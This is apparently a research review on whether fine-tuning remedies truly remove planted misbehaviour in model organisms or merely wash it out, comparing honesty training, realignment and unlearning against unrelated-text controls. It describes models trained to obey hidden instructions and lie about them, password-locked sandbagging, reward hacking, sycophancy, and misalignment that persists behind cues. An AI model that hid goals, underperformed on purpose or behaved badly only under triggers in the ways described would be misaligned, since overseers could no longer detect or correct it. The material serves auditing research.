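After self-report training, the model obeyed only 14 of the instructions but confessed 103 times, so at least 89 of its confessions were about instructions it hadn't followed. It made at most 1 true confession before the training and at most 14 after. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that both methods had made a secretive model candid.

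The overall confession rate mixes two quantities:

$$P(\text{confess}) = P(\text{confess}\mid\text{obeyed})\,P(\text{obeyed}) + P(\text{confess}\mid\text{disobeyed})\,P(\text{disobeyed}).$$

The auditor wants to know the first conditional probability, which is how often the model confesses when it has something to confess. Once obedience has fallen to 8%, the second term has a weight of 92% and can produce a high overall confession rate even if the first probability is zero. Confession should therefore be measured only in conversations where the behaviour still occurs.

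The generic honesty training shows that this precaution isn't enough by itself. Basani and colleagues report that true confessions stayed comparatively rare, at about 11.9%. If this is a share of the same 176 prompts, which fits the counts, the model confessed in 21 of the 22 cases where it had obeyed the hidden instruction (95%) and in 137 of the 154 cases where it had not (89%). On prompts with no hidden instruction, it confessed about half the time. A confession from this model is therefore almost no evidence that it obeyed a hidden instruction, so an auditor needs the false confession rate too.

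The wording of the confessions suggests that they came from the training set. One prompt given to the model after self-report training combined a request to expand a sentence with a secret instruction to answer in Russian. The model wrote, "That was a lie." When the user asked about side-objectives, it replied, "Yes, my last answer was not the truth." Both sentences are in the training set, and the model produced them in conversations where they made little sense. The unmodified model's self-reports may also be unreliable. A researcher who works on lie detection commented under the post that an off-the-shelf Llama 70B sometimes confesses to having been trained to underperform.

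For self-report fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained the model on all of the assistant's turns, including the wrong first answers, so half of the conversations also taught it to say something false.

### What Alpaca did

Basani and colleagues ran an unrelated-text control in which 500 Alpaca examples cut obedience as far as the 770 examples of self-report training did, so the fall was not specific to honesty training. The organism's behaviour also did not persist. Confessions rose after the Alpaca training too, mostly in conversations where the model no longer obeyed, so we can't credit all of the confessions to honesty training.

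The team tried to make the behaviour last, but failed. In a smaller Llama, they raised the rank of the LoRA adapters from 8 to 256, and obedience collapsed at every rank. At rank 256, the model falsely confessed on 53% of clean prompts. They also merged the organism's adapter into the model's weights before starting the honesty training with a new adapter, but obedience fell from 29% to 5%.

The fragility is surprising because about nine-tenths of the organism's original training data was ordinary Alpaca chat. In the Llama backdoor experiments, further training on data similar to the clean part of the data used to install the backdoor mostly left it in place, but here such training removed the behaviour almost completely. LoRA may explain the difference, since those backdoors were installed by full fine-tuning, but nobody has tested this.

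The model might only have lost its ability to decode Base64, a skill that further training could easily disturb. The team therefore tested another organism, which had learned never to write the word "smile" and did not need to decode anything. This rule did not survive unrelated training either. After fine-tuning on 4,000 Alpaca examples, the organism used the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts that invited it (87.5%).

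In the comments, other researchers asked about organisms made in different ways, and Basani ran some quick tests. These are small and informal, but they cover cases that the post left out:

| Organism | Further training | Before | After | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | Self-report | 88% | 0% | 25 |
| Believes Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in 2024 | Alpaca | 77% | 29% | 48 |

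The flattery organism had learned its behaviour from synthetic documents, which some researchers think change a model more deeply than example conversations do. Self-report training removed the flattery, and training on Alpaca gave very similar results. Before self-report training, the model answered a question about when the Berlin Wall fell with a long compliment on the user's curiosity. Afterwards it replied "1985", which is wrong, possibly because the self-report data contained wrong answers. The retrained model confessed to hidden objectives in 4 of 25 conversations, each time falsely.

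One commenter had predicted that the Sheeran belief would survive further training better than the rule about encoded instructions. The commenter reasoned that the rule is new and doesn't help the model predict ordinary text, so further training can remove it without making those predictions worse, whereas the belief alters something the model already knew about the Olympics. The prediction was partly right. Assuming a model without the false belief would score zero, about 38% of the belief's effect remained, compared with a tenth of the organism's obedience to hidden instructions. However, the belief was in a Qwen model and the hidden instructions were in a Llama, so the kind of knowledge may not explain the difference.

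### Results that nobody can interpret yet

Wang and colleagues tested honesty methods on the hidden-instruction organism, among others. Generic honesty training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five test settings, three of which used models trained to lie. But they did not report how often the hidden-instruction models still obeyed after the training. If a model has stopped obeying but is scored as though it still does, its true denials count as lies and its false confessions count as honest. So we can't tell how much of the improvement is honesty, at least for this organism.

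The original self-report result is harder to explain by washout, since the hidden goals were in the prompt. In a run described in private correspondence with other researchers, Li and colleagues trained only on the honest second answers and left out the training on false first answers. This had roughly no effect on the later tests, but it is a weak control for the effect of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4.1 already gave honest second answers every time before training, so the run had almost nothing to teach it and probably barely changed the weights. Showing whether the full method's effect is specific to honesty training would require a control that trains on text unrelated to honesty and changes the model as much as the full method did.

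These organisms may not have been lying in the first place. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or might produce it as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many existing organisms fail this test, which makes both positive and negative results from earlier work on lie detection hard to interpret. The paper surveys seven families of organisms, and most had only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The organisms' makers had mostly checked that the behaviour appeared. If an organism has no belief to conceal, honesty training can only change what it outputs, which training on Alpaca can also do.

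### Censored models

Some models conceal information even though no researcher trained them to do so for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used Chinese models that their developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Qwen3 models often refuse or give false answers when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

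The team wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that complete answers should contain. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The smaller of their two models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after. The training conversations had nothing to do with China, so the model can't have learned the facts from them.

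Washout, the loss of recently trained behaviour, would help an auditor in this experiment, who is looking for knowledge that the model was trained to withhold. If further training destroys the habit of withholding, the model will state the facts and the auditor can check them against other sources. Washout ruins the audit of the hidden-instruction organism because the trained habit is what the auditor wanted to learn about.

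Casademunt and colleagues included generic Alpaca training as a control to test whether the honesty data mattered, and it also made the models more truthful. One of the researchers later commented that Alpaca training was "similarly effective" to honesty training, whereas the team concluded in the paper that the honesty data still did better. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only ten development questions, and the team used the same ten to pick the best of nine honesty datasets for each model. They then tuned the chosen dataset's training further. The run that revealed 73% of the facts used a learning rate ten times that of the comparison with Alpaca, so the 47-point gain has no matching control.

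In a second control, the team kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with new ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. Training on these left honesty about the same or lowered it, so not all further training undoes the censorship. The researchers suggest that the original Alpaca answers, which come from a Western model, may have introduced some non-Chinese values. The new answers may also have been closer to Qwen's own style and so changed the weights less. Measuring the size of the weight changes would help separate these explanations.

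The whole benefit of honesty training looks specific to that training when the control is fine-tuned on DeepSeek's answers, but only a small and uncertain part of it does when the control is fine-tuned on the original Alpaca data.

The same pattern appeared without training. Putting 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs before the question made Qwen3-32B much more honest, but random chat in the same position also helped noticeably. The team thinks most of the gain comes from filling the context rather than from the honesty of the examples, because a filled context seems to make the model less likely to refuse.

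The study also avoids the problem of vanishing behaviour in a separate test, where the honesty-trained models judged answers that the original censored models had given. Fine-tuning can't remove falsehoods from saved transcripts, so there is still something to detect. Honesty training helped the smaller model classify these answers but didn't help the larger one. Basani's experiment could use the same design by showing the trained model a conversation in which the untrained organism obeyed a hidden instruction, then asking about it. Both arms would then be tested on the same cases, but the test would not show whether the model can report on its own hidden behaviour, since it might simply notice that the answer is in Polish.

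### Recovering a hidden ability

Auditors also use fine-tuning to find out what an underperforming model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

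On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Good demonstrations in one subject usually recovered ability in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' performance. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. If enough training removed the lock whatever the answers contained, good and poor answers should have led to the same performance, so the content of the answers matters.

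Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from the weak model that they were already imitating. These answers contain no hint of the hidden ability, yet accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The gain was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was largest when training ran for four times as many passes through the data. But the weak model's answers are not a neutral control, because they are examples of the behaviour that the lock produces. Training on unrelated text would not reinforce that behaviour and might unlock more of the hidden ability.

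In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied models that *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, by withholding security flaws they have found in code. They report that early versions of these models stopped withholding flaws after fine-tuning on any data, even unrelated data. In a version they had hardened against training, the withholding partly survived.

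Unrelated text therefore seems able to undo some of the concealment that good demonstrations undo, although good demonstrations may need far fewer steps. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues have some evidence that the stage of training at which a model is locked also matters. Among small models that learned to apply chains of simple functions, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning. The models locked from the start also seemed not to show the slight gain from the weak model's answers, though the researchers call that result preliminary.

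An audit can also make the control central to its method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) studies five organisms, each with one hidden behaviour: impulsivity, leaving out risks, avoiding shutdown, flattery or laziness. The researchers trained every organism on every behaviour, using 450 examples in which an assistant openly shows it and changing only 5% of the model's parameters. The auditor looks for the behaviour that an organism learns unusually fast, which is a form of the savings test from research on human memory. The four datasets that don't match the organism's hidden behaviour serve as unrelated controls.

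For four of the five organisms, training 5% of the parameters brought out the hidden behaviour about as well as training all of them, but only when the dataset matched. The exception was the lazy organism, which learned laziness no more easily than the others did. The specific effect therefore holds in four of the five cases. Washout is also less of a danger to this kind of audit, because the auditor is looking for a behaviour to appear. A model that had lost all trace of the behaviour would look like one that never had it rather than one that had revealed it.

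## Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment affects a model's answers to almost any question, so training on almost any ordinary text should reduce it. Consistent with this, very different datasets have brought misaligned answers close to zero, often within a few dozen training steps. It is much less clear whether the content of those datasets mattered. Experiments that cause the misalignment have good control datasets, such as those in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, but studies of reversing it, like the optimism experiment, have mostly left out training on neutral text. As a result, we mostly have to compare remedies with one another rather than with a neutral baseline.

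### Is correct advice a control?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained one copy of the misaligned model on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps, which used fewer than 150 examples, the secure-code copy scored 0.1% on their measure of misalignment, due to a single ambiguous answer, and the health-advice copy scored 0.5%.

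Health advice is unrelated to code, so it is a fair control for the claim that secure code works by correcting the particular fault the model learned. Training on it worked almost as well as training on secure code, so correcting the fault explains very little of the recovery. But health advice is also an example of good conduct, so the experiment has no control for the claim that such examples realign a model.

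Under the OpenAI team's theory, correct advice on any subject should reverse emergent misalignment. The team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they call it a *toxic persona*. Strengthening the pattern misaligned the original model, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Correct advice could work by weakening this persona. Raw web pages might do the same, but the team didn't test any text of that kind, so the verdict on specificity is "cannot be told". The verdict on persistence is the same, because nobody trained the realigned copies any further.

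After the second round, the copy trained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the copy trained on health advice, though this difference barely showed in their answers to the open-ended questions. The team suggests that training in the original domain comes closer to undoing the first fine-tune, while training in another domain mainly suppresses the spread of its effects to other subjects.

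Fine-tuning can reduce misalignment even when the training text is harmful. In one experiment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* trained misaligned student models to learn from an aligned teacher model, using 800 of the harmful question-and-answer pairs that had misaligned the students. Misalignment fell to an average of 3.3% in one model and 0.4% in another, presumably because the students learned from the teacher's predictions on those texts rather than from the texts themselves.

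In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of remedies on one model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on Betley's 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Training it on 500 safe, helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the rate to 3.83%. Training it instead on 6,000 examples of secure code lowered the rate to 4.58%. These two results differ by less than training runs typically vary, although the secure-code set was twelve times as large.

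The team's own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the answers. The team also took misaligned answers from the organism, cut them off at random points, and had the model write the rest. The judge scored only the new part, which trained the model to recover from a bad start. After a short round of fine-tuning on the safe answers, PEARL reduced misalignment to 1.02%, slightly below the model's 1.45% before training on insecure code.

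If we treat secure code as the control, 24.9 points of PEARL's 28.5-point total effect are generic and 3.6 are specific to PEARL. But secure code also corrects the original fault, so it may reduce misalignment more than unrelated text would. Training the model to recognize its own writing is closer to a neutral control. The model sees two summaries of a news article and learns to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which one it wrote. Other researchers had proposed this as a treatment, but the data contain no advice and almost no behavior to imitate. Misalignment fell to 5.23% after this training.

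Training on summaries made clearly misaligned answers rare, which looks like a large generic effect, but it did not make the answers good. The average alignment score, which runs from 0 to 100, was 83 for the original model, 66 for the misaligned organism, 63 for the model trained on summaries, and 82 for the secure-code model. A model that has just practised answering with a single digit may give odd replies that the judge places in the middle of the scale.

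Only part of PEARL's immediate effect can be attributed to PEARL itself, since it beat every comparison but secure code alone achieved most of the reduction. Its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the set-up. With the preliminary fine-tuning, ordinary reinforcement learning left 3.15% misalignment. Without it, ordinary reinforcement learning left 0.25% and PEARL left 0.13%, both too close to zero to tell the two methods apart.

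### Training a model on its own answers

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes one of the few explicit controls in this literature. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, for example across repeated attempts at a question. Developers like it because it needs few or no human-written answers. Africa and Mani applied seven versions of it to 108 model organisms they built from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

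Each organism had one of four planted faults. Some had emergent misalignment. Others exploited loopholes in a task (*reward hacking*), such as by writing the expected test results into a program. A third group confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems (*sycophancy*). The rest relied on misleading cues when rating restaurant reviews.

Five of the methods generate new answers, or labels, and then fine-tune the organism on them in the ordinary way:

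- *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one that the model itself finds most probable.
- *Diverse decoding* generates answers by several different procedures, and a separate small model picks one.
- *Multi-view consistency* asks for the answer in three formats and keeps it only if the standard version agrees with another.
- *Self-refinement* has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
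- *Self-rewarding* has the model grade its answer and puts the grade in front of it.

The paper calls the other two methods regularisation. Both use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an added cue that tends to trigger the fault. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) trains the model to answer the cued prompt as it answers the plain one. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the cued prompt to match those on the plain one.

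For the control, each organism wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then fine-tuned each organism on its own answers, without scoring or selecting them. They did this with four of the smaller models and five random seeds, for a total of 20 control runs per fault. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The range covers the averages of the five label methods.

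| Planted fault | Control: own answers | Label methods, average | Label methods, range | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −9.1 | −27.7 to −1.5 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −1.8 | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading cues | +1.2 | −0.3 | −3.9 to +2.5 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 | −1.7 to +7.8 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The control and most of the label methods reduced emergent misalignment slightly. The control lowered the rate in 16 of 20 runs, by less than a point on average. Self-refinement lowered it the most, by 5.3 points. On reward hacking, the control achieved most of the label methods' average reduction. Diverse decoding clearly beat the control, but self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding did no better.

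A second test suggests that selecting answers adds little. In a Llama organism with reward hacking, Africa and Mani varied how many candidate answers three of the methods could choose from. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking more than training on the best of sixteen. The source of the answers mattered more. When they replaced half the labels with text from an ordinary Llama of the same size, reward hacking fell further. Most of the benefit disappeared when they used text from a much larger Llama.

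A model can improve by imitating itself, possibly because always choosing the most probable token filters out rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on 20% of its attempts at a question, its most probable answer will usually be a good one, and training on that answer makes the bad ones rarer. This training should not reduce a fault that appears in most of the model's answers.

The faults in the study differed in roughly this way. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many different forms. On average, sycophancy stayed flat or fell slightly in the control, whereas four of the five label methods raised it. Africa and Mani infer that scoring and selecting answers entrench sycophancy, but the evidence is only suggestive. In direct comparisons with the control, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse. Most of the label methods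 also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did, which might have affected the results. However, self-refinement starts from the most probable answer, like the control, and it raised sycophancy by 7.8 points.

ACT and BCT had far larger effects than the control, including about 17 points on emergent misalignment. I hesitate to credit all of this to consistency.

ACT and BCT both used a learning rate a tenth of the control's and a different kind of training data, so the control doesn't match them. They may also have damaged the models. On the MMLU exam, which has four options per question, the ACT models averaged 28% and the BCT models 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The label-method models averaged about 52% when the paper groups them by method, but about 33% when it groups the same 482 runs by base model, so these figures may be unreliable. Still, a model that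 has lost most of its competence may also be unable to exploit loopholes or give coherent bad advice. It might also become more sycophantic, because it can no longer check the user's arithmetic.

This control is limited because the misaligned model wrote the text, which may contain the fault, and because training a model on its own answers usually changes it little. In reinthal's project, training on cooking text nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, whereas training on the organisms' own answers here removed less than a point. So a method that outperforms this control might not outperform training on cooking text.

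Some consistency training methods clearly had larger effects on emergent misalignment and reward hacking than fine-tuning on unrelated text did, but others didn't. The unrelated-text control also accounts for only part of the rise in sycophancy. Consistency training had no consistent effect on how models handled misleading cues. The study included no later training, so it can't show whether changes in any of these four behaviors would persist. The results may also not carry over to larger models. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the label methods lowered emergent misalignment by 22.2 points on average but raised reward hacking by 23.0, and the researchers ran no control at that size.

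### Whether the repair lasts

If a little training can remove misalignment, a little more might bring it back. Rao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky financial advice and on safe answers to the same 6,000 questions. In their first runs, where the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, realignment seemed to make the model immune to further training on risky advice.

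In the abstract, the team writes that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but their results support a narrower claim. With matched lengths, the safe answers still realigned the model, and the risky advice could then misalign it again, so the immunity depended on the difference in length. The team doesn't report how many length-matched examples the model needed to recover, so readers can't tell whether realignment was still rapid.

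Length could matter because forty long answers contain more text than forty short ones, so equal numbers of examples can mean unequal amounts of training. The immunity is harder to explain. Perhaps the model came to associate long answers with safe advice, so that later training on short, risky answers did not affect its long answers. The team didn't test this. They also didn't train on unrelated text, either as a control or after the realignment, so we can't tell whether the realignment depended on the content of the training examples or whether it would last through further training on other text.

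He et al. ran a more informative test of relearning because they included the original model. They retrained models that had gone through different remedies on insecure code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Earlier training | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Insecure code, then news summaries | 5.23% | 14.12% | 25.68% |
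| Insecure code, then secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| Insecure code, then safe answers | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Insecure code, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Insecure code, then PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The remedies look similar in the first column and very different in the last, so comparing only the first column would miss most of what distinguishes PEARL from the near-neutral data. Training on news summaries gave no protection: the model became misaligned about as fast as one that had never seen insecure code. Secure code and safe answers gave some protection. PEARL kept misalignment below 2% throughout, and other language models used as judges confirmed that the rate stayed very low.

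None of these models relearned misalignment clearly faster than the original model, so the table doesn't show the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues found. By the formula for persistence, about 98% of PEARL's effect remained after retraining on 18,000 harmful examples, compared with 57% for the safe answers and 16% for the news summaries. Retraining on harmful examples is a harsher test than training on unrelated text, so PEARL's effect survives.

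The team also tried training on unrelated text, using 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Afterwards, misalignment was below 1% for every remedy they tested. In the model that had trained on safe answers, the rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%, so the worked solutions may reduce misalignment on their own. The team didn't train the untreated organism on them, and it might have recovered too, so the low rates are not clear evidence that the remedies persisted.

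#### The collapsed Qwen

One row from another part of the study nearly provides that comparison. He and colleagues had also trained models to cheat on a multiple-choice exam by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For questions that a model answered correctly without the hint, they counted how often it switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reduce cheating in Qwen3-4B, a small model. The cheating rate was 71.9% before it and 74.8% after. The model then trained on the 6,000 worked solutions, and the rate dropped to 5.2%. None of those solutions concerned hints, so the drop looks like a large, generic effect of fine-tuning.

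However, the remedy had also damaged the model, lowering its accuracy on questions without hints from 46.8% to 25.1%. The worked solutions raised accuracy to 50.8%, and the cheating may have disappeared as part of that repair. An undamaged model organism might have kept cheating. The rate of 74.8% is also based on few questions, because it includes only the roughly 50 of 200 test questions that the model got right without a hint.

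The row does undermine a different inference, that the other two Qwen models' repairs lasted. After the worked solutions, the model that had trained on honest answers cheated 4.5% of the time, and the one that had trained with PEARL cheated 4.0% of the time. The collapsed model, whose repair had failed completely, ended up at nearly the same level, so the low rates could be due to the worked solutions.

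In GPT-OSS-20B, training on the same worked solutions roughly doubled cheating, from 5.9% to 11.1% in models first trained on honest answers and from 2.0% to 4.1% in models first treated with PEARL. Both rates remained well below the 26.1% of the original model, which already followed hints fairly often. The unrelated text may have moved the models partway back to their original behavior. Neither specificity nor persistence can be determined for this fault, because no intact, untreated organism was trained on the worked solutions.

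### Misalignment behind a cue

All these rates depend on the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues measured how much a cue from the harmful training can change them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, which almost eliminated misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times as high as without it.

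Though ten times higher, the rate with the Python instruction was still only 0.41%, or about ten bad answers out of 2,400 over three training runs. These were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers, so some misalignment remained. But the chat data seem to have removed nearly all of the misalignment, even in the context most likely to bring it out.

Mixing the harmful and harmless data together hid much more of the misalignment. When a single training set was 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. The likely reason is that a model that trains on both kinds of data at once can fit both by learning when to misbehave, as with the backdoors that Bouger and colleagues planted among clean web text. When the chat comes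 later, nothing in it reinforces the bad behaviour.

The team found the same thing when they trained models on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained something poisonous and the rest were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. But when the question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

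The 10,000 examples of helpful chat don't address insecure code, so they serve as an unrelated-text control for the claim that a model must unlearn its bad coding. The result wasn't peculiar to one dataset, since Alpaca questions with answers from GPT-4.1 had much the same effect. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also followed the same pattern, and in DeepSeek some misalignment remained when the cue was present even after about 43,000 examples, so the original misalignment partly survives harmless training. The study doesn't compare the chat data with a targeted remedy, so we can't tell whether a targeted remedy would work any better.

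More misalignment can remain in realistic settings. The paper cites work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had become misaligned by learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

These findings bear on the other attempts at reversal because PEARL's 1.02% comes from the eight standard questions, which contain no coding cues, and OpenAI's figures also come from general questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts OpenAI's repair with health advice among several cases that look more like suppression than removal. It also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that stopping training early removed emergent misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another.

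Cues can also defeat attempts to prevent misalignment. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction that explains the bad behaviour during harmful training, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out afterwards. They hope the model will then behave badly only when told to. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code in this way behaved well without an instruction but gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

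Here the researchers did run controls, giving the same harmless instructions to the original GPT-4.1 and to models trained on secure code. Neither showed conditional misalignment. Fine-tuning on code in general therefore can't explain the effect, which is specific to the insecure code and how the models learned it. In a related experiment with wrong trivia answers, training a model on its own answers weakened such effects. Under the exact instruction used in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after learning from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after learning from another model's.

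## Unlearning: what unrelated training removes and what it brings back

Researchers can overestimate an unlearning method in two ways. They may credit it with removing facts that the model would have lost after any kind of training. They may also conclude that it erased facts that return once the model is trained on harmless, unrelated data.

The *forget set* is the data that a model should forget, and the *retain set* is the rest. The simplest unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, updates the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss.

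### Forgetting by neglect

The natural control is a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on the retain set alone. This training doesn't involve the forget set, so anything this *keep-only baseline* forgets is a side effect of training on other data. An unlearning method has a specific effect only to the extent that it outperforms this baseline.

The ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Unlike the keep-only copy, it never learned the facts, so it shows what successful unlearning would look like. A method can overshoot this target, because a model that has never read a news article still predicts it fairly well, while gradient ascent can raise the loss on it without limit. As *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out, retraining a modern language model from scratch costs too much, so most evaluations rely on substitutes.

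Benchmarks avoid retraining from scratch by using knowledge added through fine-tuning. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget, say, ten authors. For the ideal comparison, they only need to fine-tune the original model on the other 190. MUSE takes a similar approach with news articles and books. But *SoK* (2025), a survey, warns that knowledge taught by fine-tuning is prone to catastrophic forgetting. A keep-only copy might therefore forget a good deal on these benchmarks, which makes the baseline especially important there.

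Comparisons without an unrelated-text control are easy to find. *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) tested five unlearning methods on a small Qwen model with TOFU and compared them with each other and with the model before unlearning. The table shows how far each method lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap started at about 0.44 for both groups of authors.

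| Method | Fall on forgotten authors | Fall on kept authors |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| NPO | 0.131 | 0.113 |
| SimNPO | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| H2DF | 0.114 | 0.086 |

NPO and SimNPO are milder variants of gradient ascent. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set at every step, and H2DF stops raising the loss once it reaches a level typical of similar text the model never trained on.

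The drop on the kept authors is a rough gauge of general damage. It was 75% to 89% as large as the drop on the forgotten authors, which suggests that most of the forgetting was general damage. Measured by the model's loss, the damage to the kept authors was 39% to 58% as large. Neither figure replaces a keep-only baseline, since a copy trained only on the kept authors would presumably get better at them while it drifted on the rest.

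The results on MUSE's news articles look similar. SimNPO lowered the score on questions about the forgotten articles from 64.1 to 45.7, but also lowered the score on questions about kept material from 54.1 to 38.3. H2DF's results were almost identical.

One of Yao's side experiments suggests that a copy trained only on kept articles would probably have forgotten little in 50 steps. After 50 steps of H2DF, 28% of the forget examples in a validation sample had not yet reached the target loss. When Yao mixed in occasional training on kept articles, that share was 90.5%, so the added training worked against forgetting. This resembles the backdoors that survived further training on the clean text used to install them, but it is only an inference from a different experiment. For both benchmarks, we cannot tell whether these methods have a specific effect.

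### Controls in task arithmetic

An earlier line of work did better. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the behaviour they wanted to remove, and then moved the original model the opposite way. If $w_0$ stands for the original weights and $w_{bad}$ for the weights after the bad fine-tuning, the new weights are

$$w_{new} = w_0 - \lambda\,(w_{bad} - w_0),$$

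where $\lambda$ sets how far to go. The difference in brackets is called a *task vector*. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) still includes the method among the six it tests.

Ilharco's team applied this to GPT-2, using toxic internet comments as the bad data. The share of toxic text in the model's output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. As a control, they replaced the task vector with random numbers, scaled so that each layer's weights moved just as far, and toxicity stayed at 4.8%. As a second control, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on *non-toxic* comments, which lowered toxicity to 1.8%.

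The random vector is a control for the possibility that any change of that size would have had the same effect. It is weak on its own, because a random direction in a space of hundreds of millions of weights hardly interferes with anything a model has learned. The non-toxic comments are a much stronger control, because training on them is itself a plausible remedy. Of the 4-point total effect, 3 points also appeared with the non-toxic comments and only 1 was specific to the task vector. If each rate came from a thousand texts, that 1-point difference would be at the edge of what chance could produce. The results support the claim that the direction of the change mattered, but its advantage over training on non-toxic comments was small.

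### Training that brings knowledge back

Most research on the persistence of unlearning examines whether later training revives what a model seemed to have forgotten. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) named this *benign relearning* in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they set aside one book, trained the unlearned model on material from the forget set that never mentioned it, and then asked the model about that book. After training on questions about one novel by an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, the model produced the title of another, *Le Petit Sultan*.

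They did the same with a Llama model and the Harry Potter books, leaving out every sentence with the words "Hermione" or "Granger". In both experiments, the missing name came back more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been shallow, and less often if it had gone further. On TOFU, recovery dropped after about 40 steps of relearning, perhaps because the new training had begun to overwrite the answers it had revived.

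The team also tried text that anyone could obtain. GPT-4's general descriptions of the main characters led a model to reproduce sentences it had memorised from one of the novels and then unlearned. They report similar recovery on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

None of this text is as unrelated as cooking recipes, so these tests are harsher than an unrelated-text control. The unlearning partly survives them, depending on how extensive the unlearning was.

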